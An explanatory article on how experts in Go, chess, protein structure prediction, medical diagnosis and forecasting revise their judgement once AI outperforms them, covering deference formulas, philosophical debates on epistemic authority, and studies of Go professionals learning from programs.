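# How human experts change their judgement after AI outperforms them

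## When machines overtook experts in five fields, and by how much

Chess players, Go players, structural biologists, physicians and professional forecasters now work alongside computer programs that match or beat them at a task they spent years learning. A superhuman system is a program that does a defined task better than the best human practitioners. The task can be narrow. For example, KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, only plays Go.

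Experts keep working in a field after machines outperform them. Physicians still sign diagnoses, board-game professionals still compete, and many plans for controlling advanced AI rely on people to check systems that outperform them. So it matters how experts change their judgement once they know that a machine's is better. That depends partly on how much better it is, and partly on whether they can see the difference for themselves.

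### Chess and Go

Chess came first. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and the Elo rating system turns results into a scale on which a player with rating $R_A$, facing an opponent with rating $R_B$, should score on average

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

points per game. A lead of 400 rating points is therefore worth about 0.91 of a point per game.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue narrowly beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. The gap has since widened. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the strongest chess programs are rated above 3,500 on lists that compare them with one another. Those programs hardly ever play rated games against people, so the two scales may not match exactly. If they do, a gap of 600 points means the best human would score about three points in a hundred games.

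In late 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and trained by playing itself. It won 28 and drew 72 of a hundred games against Stockfish, then a leading conventional engine. Since AlphaZero had never seen a human game, its play could contain ideas that centuries of chess teaching had missed and that experts could learn from.

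In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and score points for the territory they surround. Fortune (2016) reported that experts had thought a machine victory over a professional was at least ten years away, until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a European champion in 2015. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. Lee won only the fourth game. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* compares the match to Kasparov's defeat. The following year, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China 3–0.

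In 2019 the South Korean Go professional Shin Jin-seo, then 18, lost to HanDol, a program from a Korean game publisher. According to Aju News, he told reporters that "there was a big difference in judgment" and doubted that his generation could win even with hard work.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

Shin later became world number one, and in July 2026 he played three games against KataGo in Seoul. They are the best recent measure of the gap in Go because Shin played with a handicap. As 정 (2026) explained in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*, the organisers accepted the program's superiority and gave him two stones on the board before KataGo made a move. The Chinese newspaper report 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values that head start at about 17 points. The news site report 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) gives Shin an 18.5-point lead and a 99% win probability at the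 start of the last game.

He lost the first game anyway. 천 (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, described a rout in which an unexpected early move caught Shin out, and he resigned after 245 moves. (A win probability from a Go program is an estimate for two players of roughly the program's own strength. For a human facing KataGo, 99% is far too generous.)

Shin changed his approach for the second game, choosing a long, well-studied opening sequence that fills a large part of the board early and so left KataGo less room to catch up. The plan worked until the middle of the game, when KataGo attacked and Shin said he thought for a while that he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after 299 moves. In the third game he avoided fighting almost entirely, used one well-timed attack to gain territory, and won by 11.5 points.

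Shin had a time advantage as well as the handicap, so this was not a win on equal terms. He had five hours of thinking time per game and 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to 羊城晚报, had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. The second game lasted 4 hours and 50 minutes. KataGo can have computed for at most about 50 minutes of that, and Shin had the remaining four hours. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says that humans can no longer compete on even terms and that the stones and the extra time were meant to balance the chances.

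If the head start was worth 17 to 18.5 points, KataGo won back all of them in the first game, roughly 13 in the second and 6 in the third. This is a crude measure of the gap in strength. A player who is ahead will give up a few points for safety, so KataGo's gains partly reflect Shin's caution. But KataGo would presumably have recovered more with more time. Three games by one player can't settle how large the gap is, but with a two-stone head start and more than a month's preparation, the world's best human seems to have about an even chance against KataGo playing on a short clock. That is better than most observers expected. Before the match they thought one win would be a success, and according to 观察者网, KataGo had won the great majority of its earlier two-stone games against professionals.

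### Proteins, patients and forecasts

Outside board games, it is less clear what "better than the best people" means. Protein structure prediction involves working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Organisers of a contest held every two years score each prediction by how closely its atoms match a structure determined by experiment. DeepMind's AlphaFold finished first in 2018, and its successor came close to experimental accuracy for many proteins in 2020. The experts it overtook were research groups with their own programs. Nobody had been predicting structures by eye at that level, so the relevant human skills were building and running the methods and doing the experiments.

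Diagnosis has no built-in score, so researchers have to construct one. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The physician or program reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Another model compares the final answer with the published diagnosis and rates it on a five-point scale. The researchers counted a 4 or 5 as correct, reasoning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

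Microsoft built MAI-DxO for this test. It has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one tracks the cost and one checks the work. In 2025 it reached 80% accuracy with OpenAI's o3 model, while physicians with a median of 12 years' experience scored 20%. But o3 with a simple prompt scored 78.6%, so the panel mainly reduced the average cost of a work-up, from $7,850 to about $2,400.

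A newer version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, together with Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On the very hard journal cases, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. On more typical cases, drawn from a database of American emergency department visits, it scored 80% against 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also reports that doctors scored 22% on the hard cases without reference material. Letting the doctors look things up narrowed the gap from 61 points to 47, so any figure for the human level in medicine depends a good deal on working conditions.

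There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers.

- The physicians were generalists working alone. In a real hospital such cases go to specialists or to a team, an objection that 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, passes on from the website TechCrunch. By the strict definition, then, the study does not establish a superhuman system, because the best human practitioners did not take part.
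- The patients were files. When a physician or program orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the language model holding the file invents a plausible result. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies objected to eight and found none that gave the diagnosis away, which is reassuring, but a file can't be vague about its symptoms or forget its medication.
- Some models may have met the cases before. In the 2025 study Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, partly to guard against this. The protection weakens with each new model. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) names GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the best performers in the new study, and their training data could well include some of those cases.
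- Nobody measured whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare the system's assessments of actual patients with physicians' independent ones.

The emergency results seem more informative than the journal puzzles. Journals publish these cases because they are hard to diagnose, so a doctor who fails at 64% of them may still be perfectly good at the job. A 33-point lead on fairly ordinary cases is harder to dismiss, even if the same doubts about simulation apply.

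Forecasters assign probabilities to future events, such as an election result or next month's inflation figure, and score better the closer their probabilities come to what happens. The best human forecasters are the superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. AI either overtook them very recently or is still overtaking them. In April 2026, the superforecasters' median led the best AI entry by 70.9 to 67.9 on the ForecastBench leaderboard, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, was announcing probable parity in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024.

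### Three ways to respond

Suppose a physician suspects an infection, but an AI system with a better record suggests lymphoma. She can respond in one or more of three basic ways.

**Learning** means that her own judgement improves, which shows in the decisions she makes without the machine. She works out which finding pointed to lymphoma, and the next time she orders the right test without help.

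**Discounting**, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, means giving the machine's advice less weight than its record warrants. For example, a doctor might keep her diagnosis of infection, or move only slightly towards lymphoma, although the system has been right far more often than she has on similar cases.

**Over-accepting**, usually called automation bias, means an expert takes the machine's output without enough checking and so adopts its errors as their own. For example, an expert records the machine's diagnosis of lymphoma although a test result already in the file rules it out.

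An observer can rarely tell from a single case whether an expert discounted a machine's advice, giving it less weight than it deserved, or over-accepted it, giving it more. An expert who overrides the machine, replacing its output with another, can be right by luck and still have discounted its advice. Accepting a wrong answer may have been reasonable if the expert had no way to detect the error. To judge either case, the observer has to know how good the machine is and what the expert could have checked.

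When KataGo starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended, 羊城晚报 observes, a human opponent is almost certain that it has a reply ready, and this affects both nerves and strategy. The best players therefore tend to avoid the fight. This could be a sound judgement based on KataGo's record, or it could be deference that lets unsound moves go unpunished, and the final score of the Shin match can't show which.

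### How soon an expert finds out who was right

To give a machine's judgement the right weight, an expert needs to know how often the machine is right when the two disagree. This is much easier to learn in some of the five fields than in others.

| Field | What settles a disagreement | Typical wait | What blurs the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go | Playing the position out; a program's analysis | Seconds to hours | One move among hundreds rarely decides a game |
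| Protein structure | A structure determined by experiment | Often months or longer | Many proteins never get an experiment |
| Diagnosis | A biopsy, a specialist, the course of the illness | Days to years, or never | Patients recover or move away; treatment hides the cause |
| Forecasting | The event itself | Days to years | One outcome says little about a probability |

Board games offer by far the best conditions for experts to test a program's judgement. A professional who distrusts a program's move can play on from it against the program, ten times in an evening if necessary, and see what happens. The quick verdict on each move still comes from the program being tested, but the result of a finished game does not depend on anyone's opinion, and programs have been winning those games for years.

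A machine's lead is harder to establish in forecasting, because the better forecaster can score worse on a single question. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, the machine says 70% and the expert says 60%. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. If the event happens, the machine scores 0.09 and the expert 0.16. If it doesn't, the machine scores 0.49 and the expert 0.36. The expert therefore scores better three times in ten, despite giving the less accurate probability. On average the machine leads by only 0.01 per question, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09. It would take some 340 unrelated questions of this kind before the expected lead reached twice its standard error. A lead on long-range questions is even harder to establish. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench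 Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of that benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

In medicine the problem is nearly the reverse. If the emergency department figures carried over to practice, and if physician and system made their mistakes independently, a gap of 80% against 47% would reach the same threshold after about fifteen cases. Any doctor could see that many in a few shifts, but usually nobody supplies the correct answers. The patient goes home or to another ward, and a wrong diagnosis that did no visible harm looks the same as a right one. A physician can therefore work with a much more accurate system for years without seeing clear evidence that it is more accurate, and can miss its characteristic errors for the same reason.

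An expert without such feedback has to judge the machine by its reputation, how confident its output sounds, whether its explanation seems sensible, and how sure the expert already felt. None of these is a reliable guide to accuracy. Results from Go, where players can easily test a program's advice, are therefore probably close to the best case for how well people adjust. It would be risky to assume that doctors will adjust in the same way just because the machine's lead is large.

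## How much weight an expert should give to a better judge

Whether an expert gave a machine's advice too little or too much weight depends on how far the expert should have moved toward it. For numerical estimates, this can be calculated fairly precisely from how accurate the expert and the machine are and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Weight of advice

In the usual experiment a person makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that the person covers:

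$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The weight a person gives to advice can be measured by dividing how far they move toward it by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0 and someone who adopts it scores 1. In an example from Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), a person starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155, which is a weight of 5/13, or 0.38. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are close, a small revision can change it greatly. It falls below 0 if the person moves away from the advice and rises above 1 if they overshoot it.

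### The best weight

Suppose a physician and a program each estimate how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Neither is biased, so their errors average out to zero. The physician's errors have a standard deviation (spread) of $s_H$ days and the program's $s_A$ days, and $r$ is the correlation between them: 0 if one judge's error tells you nothing about the other's, 1 if the two always err together. If the physician gives the program's estimate a weight of $w$, the error variance of her final estimate (its average squared error) is

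$$V(w) = (1-w)^2 s_H^2 + w^2 s_A^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,s_H s_A$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

$$w^* = \frac{s_H^2 - r\,s_H s_A}{s_H^2 + s_A^2 - 2r\,s_H s_A}$$

The result goes back to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining forecasts. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1990) counts it among the works that most forecasters consider seminal.

Now let the physician's typical error be two days and the program's one day, so that their error variances are 4 and 1.

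| Error correlation $r$ | Best weight on the program | Error variance at that weight | Error variance of a simple average | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | about 0.94 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |

If the two judges' errors are unrelated, including a judge who is four times worse by this measure still improves the result by a fifth, because some of the errors cancel. At $r = 0.25$ the gain is only about 6%. At $r = 0.5$ there is no gain, and the physician should defer completely, because her estimate is then statistically the same as the program's estimate with extra noise.

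The threshold of 0.5 is the smaller spread divided by the larger. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the best weight falls strictly between 0 and 1 only if the correlation is below this ratio. So the better the machine, the less correlated the expert's errors must be with the machine's for the expert to add anything. Against a program with a typical error of half a day, the physician would have nothing to add once the correlation reached 0.25.

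(Above the threshold the formula gives something odd. At $r = 0.75$ the best weight is 1.25, which means starting at the program's estimate and moving further away from one's own. If both judges fall for the same misleading clue and the physician falls harder, her estimate shows which way the program has erred. It would take a very reliable figure for $r$ to make this worth trying.)

### What a wrong weight costs

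Small departures from the best weight add little error. At $r = 0.25$ the error variance is $0.9375 + 4(w - 0.875)^2$, so the physician does better than the program alone at any weight between 0.75 and 1, and worse at any weight below 0.75. Himmelstein and Budescu put the usual average weight in advice experiments at 0.2 to 0.3. At a weight of 0.3 the physician's error variance is about 2.26, well below her own 4 but more than twice the program's.

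Very different habits can also produce the same average weight. Himmelstein and Budescu model each response as declining the advice, adopting it or compromising. A physician who always moves halfway to the program's estimate and one who keeps her own estimate half the time and copies the program's the other half both have an average weight of 0.5. At $r = 0.25$, the error variance is 1.5 for the first physician and 2.5 for the second, unless the second has some way of telling when to copy.

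The physician has to estimate $r$ from past cases. For an 80% chance of telling 0.5 from 0.25 at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about 94 patients whose length of stay she and the program both predicted. Claeskens and colleagues show that if mistakes in the weight are unrelated to the two estimates, they increase the error variance of the combined estimate by the variance of the weight times the variance of the gap between the estimates. In the worked case the gap has a variance of 4, so a weight that is typically off by 0.125 adds 0.0625, which cancels the entire advantage over copying the program.

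This is why combinations with estimated "optimal" weights so often lose to a plain average in economic forecasting. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports the same weakness in data from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, where such combinations needed a further correction to become competitive. But plain averages do well among forecasters of similar skill, so these results are not a reason for experts to split the difference with a superhuman system. At $r = 0.25$, averaging beats the better judge only if the other's typical error is less than one and a half times as large. When the machine is much better than that, the safe default for an expert who knows little about $r$ is the machine's answer.

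### Shared evidence and private information

Errors are correlated mostly because judges use the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this with a pool of independent, equally informative cues, where each judge averages some of them. If the physician has ten cues and the program has forty, the program's error variance is a quarter of hers, which matches the 4 and 1 above. The correlation between their errors, $r$, is the number of shared cues divided by 20, the square root of 10 × 40. It is 0 if they share none, 0.25 if they share five, and 0.5 if the program has all ten of hers.

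The physician can do better than a weighted average of her finished estimate and the program's. With five shared cues, the pair has 45 different cues between them, and a judge who used all 45 would have an error variance of 40/45, or about 0.89. The best weighted average has an error variance of 0.94, because the physician's estimate mixes her five private cues with five that the program has already counted. If she knows that the patient has nobody at home to look after him, she should enter that into the program or adjust its estimate for that fact alone.

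Amin and colleagues show that someone who combines the two sources correctly never does worse for seeing the machine's answer. People who treat overlapping evidence as independent, an error called correlation neglect, can do worse. If the physician again has ten cues and a weak program has only five of them, treating the program as an independent source counts those five twice and raises her error variance from 4 to about 4.4. The mistake does less harm with the strong program. If she assumes $r = 0$ when it is really 0.5, she gives the program a weight of 0.8 and gets an error variance of 1.12 instead of 1, though she believes her error variance is 0.8.

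The false confidence may be the more serious problem. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A physician and a machine each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, and independent flags from both raise it to 83.1%. But if both have read the same X-ray in the same way, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes their agreement as confirmation could start a harmful treatment.

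*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how 643 people used AI help on multiple-choice questions. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, even though people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that ideal reasoning would give it. GPT-4o, the stronger of two models, would have been more accurate alone than the person and AI together, and correcting the underweighting would have recovered about 2.6 points. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, it would have recovered almost nothing. These are old models and the participants were not experts. The paper's theoretical point probably matters more than these estimates. When someone double-counts shared evidence, some distrust of the AI offsets the error, so raising trust alone can make decisions worse.

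*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for whether experts use information that the machine doesn't have. The test pairs patients who look nearly identical in the recorded data, swaps the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs, and repeats this many times. If the doctors relied only on the record, the swaps should make little difference to how well the decisions fit the outcomes. If the real decisions fit better than almost all of the shuffled ones, the doctors must have noticed something that the record leaves out.

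The researchers applied the test to emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, whom physicians had either admitted or sent home. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but the test gave strong evidence that the physicians were using information the score lacked. A less accurate judge can therefore have valuable information that a comparison of accuracy alone won't reveal. However, a current system that reads the whole file would leave out much less than a score with nine inputs. The test also can't show that a physician would know when to overrule the score. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, come closer to showing this. They group the cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart and check whether human judgement separates them. In some groups it does, and one can identify those groups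 in advance.

An expert's private information is unlikely to stay private if a machine could obtain it. In the model of Amin and colleagues, a program that improves by collecting more cues from a fixed pool gradually picks up the expert's cues too. Eventually she contributes only information from outside the pool, such as how a patient looks when he tries to stand, and a new camera or sensor can add that to the pool. Go has no such outside information, because both players see the whole board. A Go professional therefore has a much weaker case than a doctor for claiming to know something the program doesn't. He could still differ usefully from KataGo by reasoning in other ways, and he would know better than it does which positions he can handle.

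### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers were arguing about deference long before AI made the question urgent. The best-known argument for complete deference comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) quotes Raz at length, then argues against his conclusion.

Raz concludes that the authority's judgement should replace the expert's altogether. The reasoning is easiest to follow with yes/no decisions. Suppose the machine is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the expert in 70, with independent errors. Both are right in 63 cases and both wrong in 3. They disagree in the other 34, and the machine is right in 27 of those. If the expert defers to the machine in half of the disagreements, and is no better than chance at picking which half, she gets 63 + 17 = 80 cases right. If she always defers, she gets 90. Giving the machine's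 view some weight helps only in the cases where it changes her decision, and in the rest she keeps her own, higher error rate.

Linda Zagzebski extended this from obeying to believing. In her account, an authority's belief gives a person a preemptive reason, one that replaces the person's other reasons on the question. The person can remember those reasons but no longer weighs them, much as a driver stops at a red light without considering how late he is. Her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) applies the idea even to thermometers and GPS devices, so a diagnostic program would presumably qualify. In support, she cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by betting on green in about 75% of trials, and are right only 62.5% of the time.

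Raz's argument has a proviso, however: "there is no other relevant information available". Lackey points out that several policies would beat constant deference, such as following the authority except when its answer is highly doubtful. Whether such a policy works depends on how good the expert's doubts are. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives the accuracy of a person who takes advice selectively as

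$$p_H p_A + p_H(1-p_A)(1-f) + (1-p_H)\,p_A\,h$$

where $p_H$ and $p_A$ are the accuracies of human and machine, and $h$ and $f$ are the rates at which the person follows correct and incorrect advice. With the figures above, the expert beats constant deference only if she rejects wrong advice nearly four times as readily as right advice (27/7, to be exact). If she rejects half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, she scores 90.8%. If she rejects a fifth of the right ones, she drops to 88.1%. So Lackey is correct that the better policies exist, but an expert can easily believe that she is following one when she isn't. That is also the basic difficulty with an overseer's overrides. *Beyond AI advice* accordingly finds that when the AI is more accurate, taking more of its advice improves results even for people who are bad at telling good advice from bad.

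Lackey also raises the case of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski replies that the patient would then stop regarding the doctor as an authority, but the patient has to weigh the prescription against what she already knows about pills to decide that. Lackey also notes that a person can always follow an authority without replacing her own reasons, simply because the authority's word outweighs everything else. And someone who has stopped collecting her own evidence is helpless if the authority later turns out to be bad. Lackey would treat experts as advisors, whose testimony is strong evidence to weigh with the rest.

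In the hospital example, Raz is right about the number at $r = 0.5$, since any weight below 1 on the machine's estimate makes the final estimate worse. The weighing view gives the same answer, because the correct weight on the physician's own estimate here is zero. At $r = 0.25$ or 0, replacement discards information, but the loss is small. The error variance is 1 instead of the possible 0.94 or 0.8, while splitting the difference adds far more error. Weighing seems to be the correct theory, and replacement a decent rule of thumb for people who can't tell whether they know anything the machine doesn't. Lackey's earlier paper *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* reaches a compatible conclusion, that neither adding reasons nor replacing them is right as a general policy.

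Cases of agreement are harder for the replacement view, as Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). If the physician and the program both arrive at six days, she should be more confident than the program's record alone would justify, but only if they used different evidence. She can't make that distinction if she has set her own reasons aside.

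In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) separates deferring to a person's information from deferring to her judgement. In his terminology, you treat a weather forecaster as an "expert" if you simply adopt her probability of rain. That makes sense only if she knows everything relevant that you know. If she says 5% but doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, you should treat her as a "guru" and adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. This matches the cue arithmetic above, where giving the program the physician's private cues (0.89) beat averaging the two answers (0.94).

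Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely justified, partly because nobody can be certain of having picked a good advisor. For partial deference, his rule is to ask how likely you would have thought you were to be right if, before working on the question, you had known the circumstances of the disagreement. In an example he takes from David Christensen, two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The absurdity of the second answer is one of the circumstances. Similarly, at $r = 0.25$ the physician's and the program's estimates should typically differ by about two days. If they differ by ten, something has gone wrong. Perhaps she or the program has the wrong patient's file, and the weight of 0.875 that she worked out from ordinary cases no longer applies.

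*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) proposes that users defer by default to an AI system with a proven advantage, unless the question is outside the domain where the system has proved itself, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Applying the formula to a machine that is much better than the user gives a similar result. The last exception will cause the most trouble in practice. Lange observes that users may assume an opaque but successful system has already taken their reasons into account. They could equally well assume that it hasn't, and they often can't tell from the output.

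### Adopting an answer and learning the strategy

A weight of advice of 1 shows that the expert took the machine's answer, but not that she understood it. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose colleague tells her in passing that a patient has pancreatic cancer. Matilda has no time to see the scans or hear the reasons. She may well know the diagnosis, but she can't answer the patient's questions about it, and Lackey argues that she therefore shouldn't assert the diagnosis as an expert. She also won't be any better at reading the next patient's scans.

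To find out whether an expert has learned, one has to look at later cases that she judges alone. In the worked example, learning means that $s_H$ falls. The weight of advice doesn't measure this and may even suggest the opposite, because an expert who has absorbed the program's method will often start close to its answer and have little left to adjust.

Learning from the program also changes what the physician can add to it. Suppose she keeps her ten cues, five of them private, and learns to use twenty more of the program's. Her own error variance falls from 4 to 1.33, but most of her evidence now overlaps with the program's, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.25 to about 0.72. The best weighted average of their two estimates then has an error variance of 0.96, slightly worse than the 0.94 they could reach before she learned the new cues. She is much more accurate when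 she works without the program, but no more useful for correcting it unless she keeps track of which cues are still her own.

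## What professional Go players learned from the machine, and when

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil in 2015. He had expected to win. "Losing was very hard," he said in an interview reprinted as Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. He tried fighting more after the first game, but it didn't help. People make big mistakes when they get tired or want too badly to win, but he found the program steady. Fan kept playing AlphaGo over the following months, and his world ranking rose from 633rd into the 300s. By July 2016, he was describing AlphaGo to the European Go Congress as a perfect teacher (American Go E-Journal, 2016).

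When Lee Sedol lost the third game to AlphaGo in March 2016, and with it the match, he said he "kind of felt powerless". WNYC's *Going, Going, Gone* (2016) adds that he blamed himself and didn't want people to conclude that no human could ever beat AlphaGo. By November 2019 he had reached that conclusion himself, and he retired at 36 after 24 years as a professional. He told a Korean news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". CNN (2019) carried the remark and reported that he attributed his one win to a bug in the program. In a later interview, reprinted in DT Next's *Defeated by A.I., a legend in the board game go warns*, he said that losing had meant his "entire world was collapsing". But Lee (2024) also wrote in *8 years later*, a piece for Google's blog, that students can now learn far more by studying games that AI has played.

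Researchers can use move-by-move records of professional Go games, which go back decades, to check whether players learned more. The rules forbid players to consult a program during a game, so if their moves get better, their own knowledge must have changed.

### Scoring a human move

To score a move, researchers give the position to a Go program. They compare its estimate of the player's chances after the move the player chose with its estimate after the move it would have chosen itself. The difference is the Human-AI Gap:

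$$\text{Human-AI Gap} = V(\text{program's move}) - V(\text{human's move})$$

Here $V$ is the program's estimate, in per cent, of the player's probability of winning. The Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the gap between $V$ after the program's preferred move and $V$ after the player's move. If the program gives the player a 55% chance after its own move and 51.5% after the player's, the gap is 3.5 percentage points and the index is 96.5. A player who chooses the program's move has an index of 100.

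Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, scored 1,357,523 moves from the games of 357 Korean professionals and found a mean gap of 3.49 and a median of 1.68. The typical move therefore lost little, and a minority of bad moves raised the mean.

The measure gives sensible results where researchers know what to expect. Winners had a smaller average gap than losers (3.43 against 3.88). A 13-year-old professional later confessed to using a program in an online tournament game in September 2020. Her average gap over the first 50 moves of that game was 1.02, against 2.35 in her 51 other professional games.

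The measure has a flaw, because losing the same number of points on the board can change win probability by different amounts. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale gives an example. White gets bonus points for moving second. On an empty board, the blogger's home computer estimates White's chance of winning at 60% with a bonus of 7.5 points and 44% with 6.5. A single point at the start of a game is therefore worth about 16 percentage points of win probability. Later, a player whose chances have dropped to 10% can't lose another 15 percentage points, however bad the move is. As a result, the measure exaggerates early mistakes compared with late ones. It is safer for comparing the same stage of the game in different years, which is how researchers have mostly used it.

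### AlphaGo's games, then programs to practise with

Shin, Kim and Kim used records from January 2014 to March 2020, during which players gained access to AI in two steps. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so for a year and a half after the match against Lee, players could study only its moves, including those from 50 games it had played against itself. The moves were unconventional, and professionals often argued heatedly about the reasons for them.

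On 25 October 2017, a strong open-source program called Leela Zero came out. With a study tool such as Lizzie, players could load one of their own games and see the program's candidate moves in any position, the win probability it gave each one, and the sequence it predicted would follow. They could also see how much their own move had lowered their chance of winning. Anyone who disagreed with the program could try a different move and see its reply.

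The average gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory, but fell clearly once the open-source programs were available. The fall came in moves 1 to 50. From move 51 to move 140, the curves for before and after overlap, although professionals lose most to the program in these moves and so have most to gain. Shin and colleagues suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to draw general lessons from them.

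South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Men serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. A professional in the army can play at most about once a month and has neither the time nor the computer to study with a program. The researchers identified players who were serving when the programs appeared and had no access to them for at least six months. These players did not improve significantly. After October 2017, the gap fell by 0.28 points more for players with access than for those without it (standard error 0.09). To check whether military service itself worsened play, the researchers looked at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no significant effect on the quality of their moves.

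This is good evidence that access to the programs caused the improvement, but much weaker evidence that AlphaGo's games taught players nothing. For the period when only those games were available, the same comparison gives a difference of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.13, so the true effect could have been as large as the later one. The main evidence that players learned almost nothing in that period is the flat trend among professionals as a whole.

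Shin and colleagues conclude that experts learn from seeing an AI's reasoning, not from seeing its actions alone. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the data. Leela Zero supplied numerical evaluations and continuations for any position a player entered, whereas AlphaGo had left behind about a hundred games. But Leela Zero didn't explain its moves as a teacher would. It gave players far more material, a way to examine their own mistakes and a view of the program's analysis all at once, and game records can't separate the effects of the three.

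Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, date the change slightly earlier, to February 2017, when a program called Leela adopted a method like AlphaGo's. They scored the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019, or 749,190 moves by 1,241 players from several countries. Before then, the average move was 2.47 points worse than the program's choice. Afterwards, the gap was 0.76 points smaller on average.

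The improvement was gradual. Trend estimates put players about 0.15 points ahead of the old trend in the first quarter after the release and about 1.3 points ahead by the end of 2019. This looks more like the result of years of study than of a few tricks that everyone copied at once. Most of the gain came after Leela Zero, which also fits the later date.

Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a much weaker program. They take this to mean that professionals needed a program better than themselves, not just any program to practise with. That seems likely, although professionals may not have bothered with a program they could easily beat.

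### Seventy years of opening moves

In 2023 Shin, Kim and colleagues published a larger study, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, simulating 10,000 continuations for each move. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game because the earlier work had found learning only there. To their surprise, decision quality had improved very little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, but it rose steeply after 2016 and 2017.

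The researchers also measured how early in each game the first move came that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. Over the decades this move had come later and later, because the archive of known sequences kept growing. After superhuman programs arrived, it suddenly came earlier.

To connect novelty with quality, they ran a regression on all the moves, which allowed for differences between players and between move numbers. These are the resulting differences in the Decision Quality Index, compared with an ordinary move before superhuman AI:

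| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.608 | +0.505 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.598 |

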